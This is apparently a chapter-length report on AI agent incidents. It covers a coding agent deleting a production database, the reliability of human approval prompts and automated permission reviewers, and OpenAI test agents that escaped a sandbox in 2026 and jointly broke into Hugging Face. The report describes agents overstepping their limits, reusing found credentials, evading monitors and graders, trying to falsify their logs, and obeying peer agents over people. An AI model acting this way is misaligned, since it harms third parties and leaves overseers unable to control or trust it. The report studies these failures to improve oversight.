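Delayed deletion would have reduced the incident to a short interruption. Railway already held data for 48 hours when customers deleted a volume through its website, but it carried out API requests immediately. It later extended the delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). With that delay in place, the volume would have joined a queue and Railway would have emailed Crane a link to cancel the deletion. He was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the real deletion, so he would almost certainly have used the link in time. A business that closes for the weekend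 might not, since the 48 hours after a Friday afternoon deletion end on Sunday afternoon.

The delay covers only deletions that go through Railway. In the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, described losing business records to a delete command run inside the database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A forum reply explained that those safeguards didn't apply because the storage volume was intact.

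The last remedy is for the service to hold a deletion until a person confirms it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, but his first suggestion is typing the volume's name, which an agent could also do. A message to the owner's phone would be better. In the replay, Crane learns that something is about to delete his production database during work on a test system, and he refuses. The drawback is that this would disrupt automated scripts, which rely on the API acting without a person present.

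Confirmation would have helped Grigorev less, because he saw the destroy command coming and thought it made sense. It would have worked only if the request had named the live database and he had read it. Approval gates often fail because people don't read the request. The service must also detect which commands are dangerous. In the Opus 5 case, the agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool empties a scratch database before it starts, and the agent had given it the live database instead. All 22 tables were wiped, and the backups saved only part of the data. A rule requiring confirmation for every command with "delete" in its name would have missed this one.

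Replit makes its own agent and hosts the apps that people build with it, so it could change both. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company made the changes. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action himself.

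### Whether these are ordinary engineering faults

Engineers knew all of these remedies long before AI agents, and arguably the agents only exposed faults that somebody would have hit eventually. At Railway, another customer had already hit them. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* using the same API command to delete the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Long before that, tlonny had asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to keep backups from being deleted along with a wiped volume.

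The people who lost data partly agree. Grigorev says the incident was his own fault. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data on the platform.

This argument explains the extent of the damage better than it explains how the damage began. An ordinary script that meets a login problem stops with an error message rather than searching unrelated files for another credential and using it on a volume nobody mentioned. A person might do that, but Railway argues that people hesitate before a destructive command, while agents go on to the next step. Railway has an interest in saying so because its own API carried out the deletion, but the agent's behaviour at PocketOS fits the description.

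Agents also run far more work sessions than people do. Suppose that, for people and agents alike, one session in 10,000 ends in an attempt to delete the wrong volume. A company with 1,000 sessions a year would expect one such accident a decade. If it adopted agents and ran 50,000 sessions a year, it would expect five a year. Years of safe use by people are therefore poor evidence that a token with excessive permissions will be safe with an agent. Nobody knows the true rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of sessions, and Cyera sells security products.

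## Permission prompts in coding agents: how well human approval works

A request to confirm the deletion of a live database, like the one PocketOS lacked, is rare and alarming. But developers who approve a coding agent's actions one by one can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and they may have stopped reading them by the time a dangerous command comes up.

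### How an approval gate works

The gate first classifies the agent's requested action. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and how easily they can be reversed. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review. Medium-risk actions also run, but the operator is notified. The gate holds high-risk or irreversible actions until a person approves them.

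The reviewer then needs to see what the action will do, which the text of a command often doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 to prompts that showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

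One remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and report what changed. In a test case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked for a database migration, and the command that performed it also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed the command, but a report of its effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. This wouldn't work for a bank transfer, because the effects that matter occur only when the transfer is actually made.

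An approval should cover only the action that the reviewer saw. If a developer approves a script and the agent edits it before running it, the developer never approved the version that runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this gap between approved and executed actions. To prevent this, the permission system has to store the exact command, its target and the contents of any script, and ask again if any of them changes. A "don't ask again" button instead extends one approval to future actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

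If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't run. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default for a database deletion is to refuse it. The second reviewer matters more for the hospital agent's potassium order, because refusing it could leave a patient untreated. The gate also records who decided, when and why.

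The approval check has to be outside the model because a model may not follow an instruction to ask for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

An agent may also fail to notice that there is anything to ask about. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine operations task, with instructions that varied in clarity and confirmation of individual actions turned off. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it affected the wrong object or did more than the task required. The agents were barely more hesitant when the wording placed the task on a shared or live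 system.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The broadest data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents. Anthropic can't reliably group these calls into sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but people use it overwhelmingly for software development.

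In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. Some of the riskier groups of actions involved patients' medical records and reactive chemicals in laboratories.

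Claude made all these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. When the researchers validated the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on what the method can detect. But a customer might review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see, which would raise the true figure. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades may never have taken place.

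Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that makes one payment. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many deployments could do irreversible harm.

In the Claude Code data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the change may have other causes. Claude Code required approval for every action by default at the time, so new users started with prompts even if they didn't want them, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

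The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, although a correction may sometimes do that. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying attention to the work, but they are weak evidence that these users would catch a harmful command in time.

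### Why people approve almost everything

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Most prompts are for safe commands, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

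Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure directly how closely people attend to permission prompts. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study was about. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

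Developers protecting their own systems might do better than these testers, who had nothing at risk. But low stakes can't easily explain why detection fell during the session, since the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue is the likely cause, unless the people who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They may have welcomed some of the ones they allowed, since 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

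Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Conditions are usually much worse with coding agents. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and very few of those commands are harmful. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

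Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports (*Bias in the Loop*). They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Refusing a permission prompt can also take extra effort, because the user may have to find another way to do the work, whereas approving takes one click.

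Programmers can miss mistakes even when they believe they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, that rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

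A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and reviewing code takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the result may not apply to prompts.

Automation bias isn't universal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's, whereas someone answering a permission prompt sees the agent's proposal first and may never form an independent view. A prompt could ask the reviewer which database the task should affect before showing which one the command would change, but reviewers would tolerate this only for rare requests.

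### Automated reviewers and their errors

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by handing most decisions to another model. That model can let through an action the user didn't authorise (a miss) or stop one the user did authorise (a false block).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of these systems. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of tools, which could include instructions hidden in web pages and files. But without this information, it may be unable to tell whether a job number in a command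 belongs to the user or to a colleague.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. If the agent is running where no user can respond, the system shuts it down.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's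 history.

Cursor's auto-review can inspect files before it decides whether to block an action, so it can read a script rather than judge it only by name. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that auto-review blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The article gives no rate for misses or false blocks, so readers can't tell how often auto-review's decisions are right.

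Other reviewers have done much worse in independent tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer where some belonged to other people. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because it exempts file edits from review and the agent sometimes made the forbidden change by editing a file. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

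In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of three products, including Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same set of tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They then added to each request a sentence specifying exactly what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Test | Reviewer | Misses | False blocks |
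|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

The vague requests were a stress test, so their miss rates aren't estimates for ordinary use. They do show that these reviewers can't reliably enforce a limit that nobody has stated. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule against the action appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

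Using a stronger model didn't solve this. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The researchers took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so users won't often write limits this complete. Even so, an operator who writes down which environment and whose files an agent may touch helps both the agent and its reviewer.

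People may well do as badly on vague cases, which neither group of researchers tested them on. Auto mode blocked 89% of the blatant commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also found unrequested harm as severe as damage to production systems in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

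### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and two of them are harmful. The average number caught is:

caught = harmful actions × share sent to the reviewer × share the reviewer detects

Suppose there are two harmful actions a day. If a tired reviewer sees all actions and detects 20% of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day. If a filter sends 90% of the harmful actions to a reviewer who detects 80% of those, the reviewer catches 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 a day. The number of harmful actions that get through falls from 1.6 a day to 0.56.

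Most of the gain comes from assuming that the reviewer's detection rate quadruples. If it stayed at 20%, the filter would slightly reduce the number caught, to 0.36 a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to the example. In its mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired, sending every risky action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer.

Evidence from people is less clear. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that fewer prompts help, but even the fresh testers were far below 80%. In another part of Yan's experiment, an automated filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and still showed participants all seven unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9% of those actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts, though the session may have been too short for anyone to tire. The 80% is therefore a target for a reviewer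 who gets few, clear requests, and it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

The filter's own performance matters less, provided it sends on enough of the harmful actions. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, the filter has to send on only a quarter of all harmful actions for the two stages to catch as many as the tired reviewer. A filter that did as well as auto mode did on blatant commands would easily exceed that. But if it did as badly as Codex's reviewer did on vague requests and sent on only 7%, the two stages together would catch 0.11 harmful actions a day.

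Whether the reviewer stays alert depends on how often the filter flags harmless actions. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate, it would wrongly flag about four of the 998 harmless actions. At the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code, it would flag about 369, and the reviewer would soon be tired again.

The example also gives every harmful action the same weight. A filter that catches nine minor mistakes but misses the deletion of a database has a 90% detection rate, even though it missed the most serious harm.

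Auto mode usually blocks the action itself instead of sending it to a second reviewer. In the example, that would stop 1.8 harmful actions a day rather than 1.44, because no person could wrongly approve an action the filter had caught. A person is still useful for releasing harmless actions that the filter blocks by mistake. Auto mode's classifier is never supposed to approve the worst actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

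### Approving each action or supervising the work

Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment and the worked example both support the point. Anthropic has already reduced interruptions in its own products. Interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

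Supervision suits work in which mistakes develop slowly and people can undo them. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version, but nobody can step in during a nine-second database deletion. Long quiet stretches may also make supervisors worse at their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

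Approving a plan before work starts is a useful compromise. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people consider plans carefully, and approving one plan can replace dozens of prompts. But a plan can't cover actions the agent adds later, such as searching for another password when the first one fails.

Irreversible actions therefore still need a separate check, and there may be few enough of them for a person to review each one properly. If the 0.8% from the autonomy study applied to the agent in the example, its reviewer would see eight requests a day instead of 1,000. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise, since a harmless-looking script can drop three database tables. When a task doesn't require dropping tables, least privilege avoids this problem by denying the agent permission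 to drop them.

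## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without approval gates or automated reviewers, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Agents escaped the sandbox, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May but did not stop everything involved until 29 July.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

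The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to find out how well the model can hack and what safeguards it needs.

A model that refuses to hack would score badly on these tests however skilled it was. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had therefore reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. OpenAI's August technical report adds that the agents lacked the standing instructions and automated reviewers that its commercial agents have. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it didn't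 run them on these tests.

The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which gave each agent its own isolated virtual computer and was supposed to keep the agents off the public internet and apart from one another. Because many tasks require extra software, the agents shared an internal service that downloaded software packages for them. This service had internet access, and the agents got out by exploiting flaws in it.

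Switching off the model's safeguards makes sense when measuring its skill, but it left little besides the sandbox to contain agents capable of attacking it. As at PocketOS, work on a test system had become a critical deployment.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

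### Warnings from May to July

The misbehaviour began in training, before any hacking test. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files, but couldn't open them because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break into the package service to get them. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents that were supposed to work alone were using the service as a shared message board. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet.

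An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The warning didn't reach the people who would later lead the response, and the agents carried on through June.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the run and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

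OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so signs of hacking looked like the test working normally. If so, the alert was correct but didn't help the staff tell whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or something else.

The agents' heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the flaw behind the takeover, told the service's developer about it and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

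According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. But the internal team had seen it in May, and the responders had described it on 27 June. The July repair closed one security flaw but left the agents with the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out. They found one within a day of the restart. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they had a new message board.

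### Three days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained secret files from Hugging Face's live systems, and by 16:07 UTC they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several computer clusters.

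Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site, and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. One agent changed a private repository and drafted a proposal to merge the change, but the change never reached the live service. The agents used a stranger's application on the cloud platform Modal as a base, and also used accounts belonging to users of other services.

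No agent alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. None looked for a way to report. Giving agents a reporting channel would be easy, but so few thought of reporting that a channel alone would probably have changed little.

Agents stayed silent even though many had written that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI quotes other agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but they had no way to stop the hundreds that did. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the email wasn't sent.

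The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents but don't know what it was. OpenAI's chronology lists no event at that time. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

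Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

### Ten days to stop everything

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account.

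Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used them to interfere with the tool, but because the credentials were within the agents' reach, the tool no longer counted as an independent safeguard.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at the company. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

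Stopping the agents took five steps:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs already under way |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and the sandboxes' access to outside networks and the package service |
| 23 July | Reported shutdown of all work involving the family of research models, with their files locked away |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model in the attack, and of models derived from it |
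| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which OpenAI had only now identified |

The last step came ten days after the first, and 32 days after the staff on call had advised against stopping.

Halting a test stops only the agents taking that test. The same model may be running in other experiments under other names, and OpenAI needed days to find them all. Halting agents also doesn't undo what they have set up. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across keys left behind by the earlier ones and used them to regain administrator access. A kill switch that had worked perfectly on 13 July would have left those keys in place. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

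### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Some may be difficult rather than impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited using the intended vulnerability. That is more than the 22% of tasks that the models never answered correctly, perhaps because agents found some flags by other routes.

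Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other vulnerability. OpenAI describes the result as "difficult tasks without a safe exit", because agents had no acceptable way to give up on a task they couldn't solve.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task and 0 for anything else. A cheat with a 2% chance of working earns 0.02 points on average, while an honest report that the task is broken earns nothing. A model trained on these scores will tend to learn to keep trying. If a correct report earned 0.5 points, cheating would score higher on average only if it had more than a 50% chance of working.

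OpenAI found that it had rewarded this kind of behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In the hacking tests, agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Persistence is useful when an agent can solve its task, but these agents mostly used the extra time to look for a way around the task.

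The agents' habit of working together probably came from training too. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an official tool, and it believes the models extended this habit to unofficial channels. Agents then took instructions from one another too readily. One agent hesitated because running its code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, in place of a person's approval, and went ahead.

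The attack couldn't improve the agents' scores. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the main message board. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Much of the intrusion was a search for information about this grader. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such grader, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

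The same belief led agents to try to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found agents testing this on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were obvious, but they can't exclude subtler ones. Investigators of a future incident may not be able to trust an agent's log the way people could after the databases were deleted.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, though some research was resuming under new controls.

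The new sandboxes have two separate layers of network control, so an agent that breaks through one should still have to get through the other. Agents doing high-risk work are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except for stored copies of pages that a particular task needs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still use. This addresses the old sandbox's main weakness, a single service that connected agents to each other and to the outside world.

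Monitors that read models' written reasoning must now cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the people on call confirmed that something was wrong but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it unless they had a reason to continue.

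The rule would have made a large difference on 19 July if it had applied to that day's alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it had met that target and the decision had taken another 30 minutes, the pause would have come by about 13:03, about 100 minutes before the agents read the central store of secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident, so detecting it is only weak evidence that they would detect the next one. Anthropic's reasoning monitors missed that company's most serious incident. OpenAI's rule still depends on people answering the page, and the company is working on automatic shutdown for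 when they don't.

Another tool in development would halt tests across the company by task, type of agent or type of work. If it works, it could reduce the five steps in the table to one or two. A revised incident plan will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart might have mattered most in July, because the people in charge did not know about the message board when OpenAI approved the restart.

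OpenAI is extending its use of training graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test for that behaviour, which is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around the failure seen in this incident.

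OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made the attack far less likely. When it repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than 100-fold. Codex's automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own tests.

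In the independent tests described earlier, Codex's reviewer missed at least 20% of unauthorised actions even when the request stated the permitted scope, as ExploitGym's instructions did. If each attempt had a 20% chance of getting through, independently of the others, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. When agents use a message board to share whatever works, one success can be enough for all of them. A miss rate that is tolerable for a single agent may therefore be far too high for a thousand agents that can communicate.

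### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described AI models that had escaped and hacked another company to steal test answers. In its first account, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". The Cloud Security Alliance published a comparison of the incident to an industrial accident that spreads beyond the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that AI systems have cheated on benchmarks for years, but argues that anyone who describes the incident as less than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

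There is strong evidence that cheating was the agents' main motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and labelled this as the primary motive for around 60. Another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail. They concluded that the agents were trying to understand the grader more than to steal answers, which corrects the early accounts. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also softened its statements about answer keys.

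The agents also made little visible effort to deceive people. The clearest exceptions were the misleading descriptions they attached to malicious files and code at Hugging Face. They did try to get past automatic security checks and the imagined grader. Their behaviour doesn't look like a plan to escape human control permanently.

The agents also did things that cheating on an assigned task doesn't explain. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. In the sample of 100, 66 agents showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, though nobody at OpenAI had assigned those aims.

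The incident is best described as recklessness on a very large scale, mixed with some goals the agents picked up from each other. Calling it cheating doesn't make it less serious, because the agents still knowingly broke into another company's systems. The distinction between cheating and acquired goals matters more for choosing a remedy. Giving agents a safe way to give up removes much of their reason to cheat, but it does less to stop an agent that has finished its own task and attacks a company because other agents ask for help.

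OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. In August, OpenAI called the incident a warning that today's models make loss of control possible. People regained control in this case, and the incident would probably count only as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, although the agents ran for weeks after the first warning.

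### An outside investigation of one week

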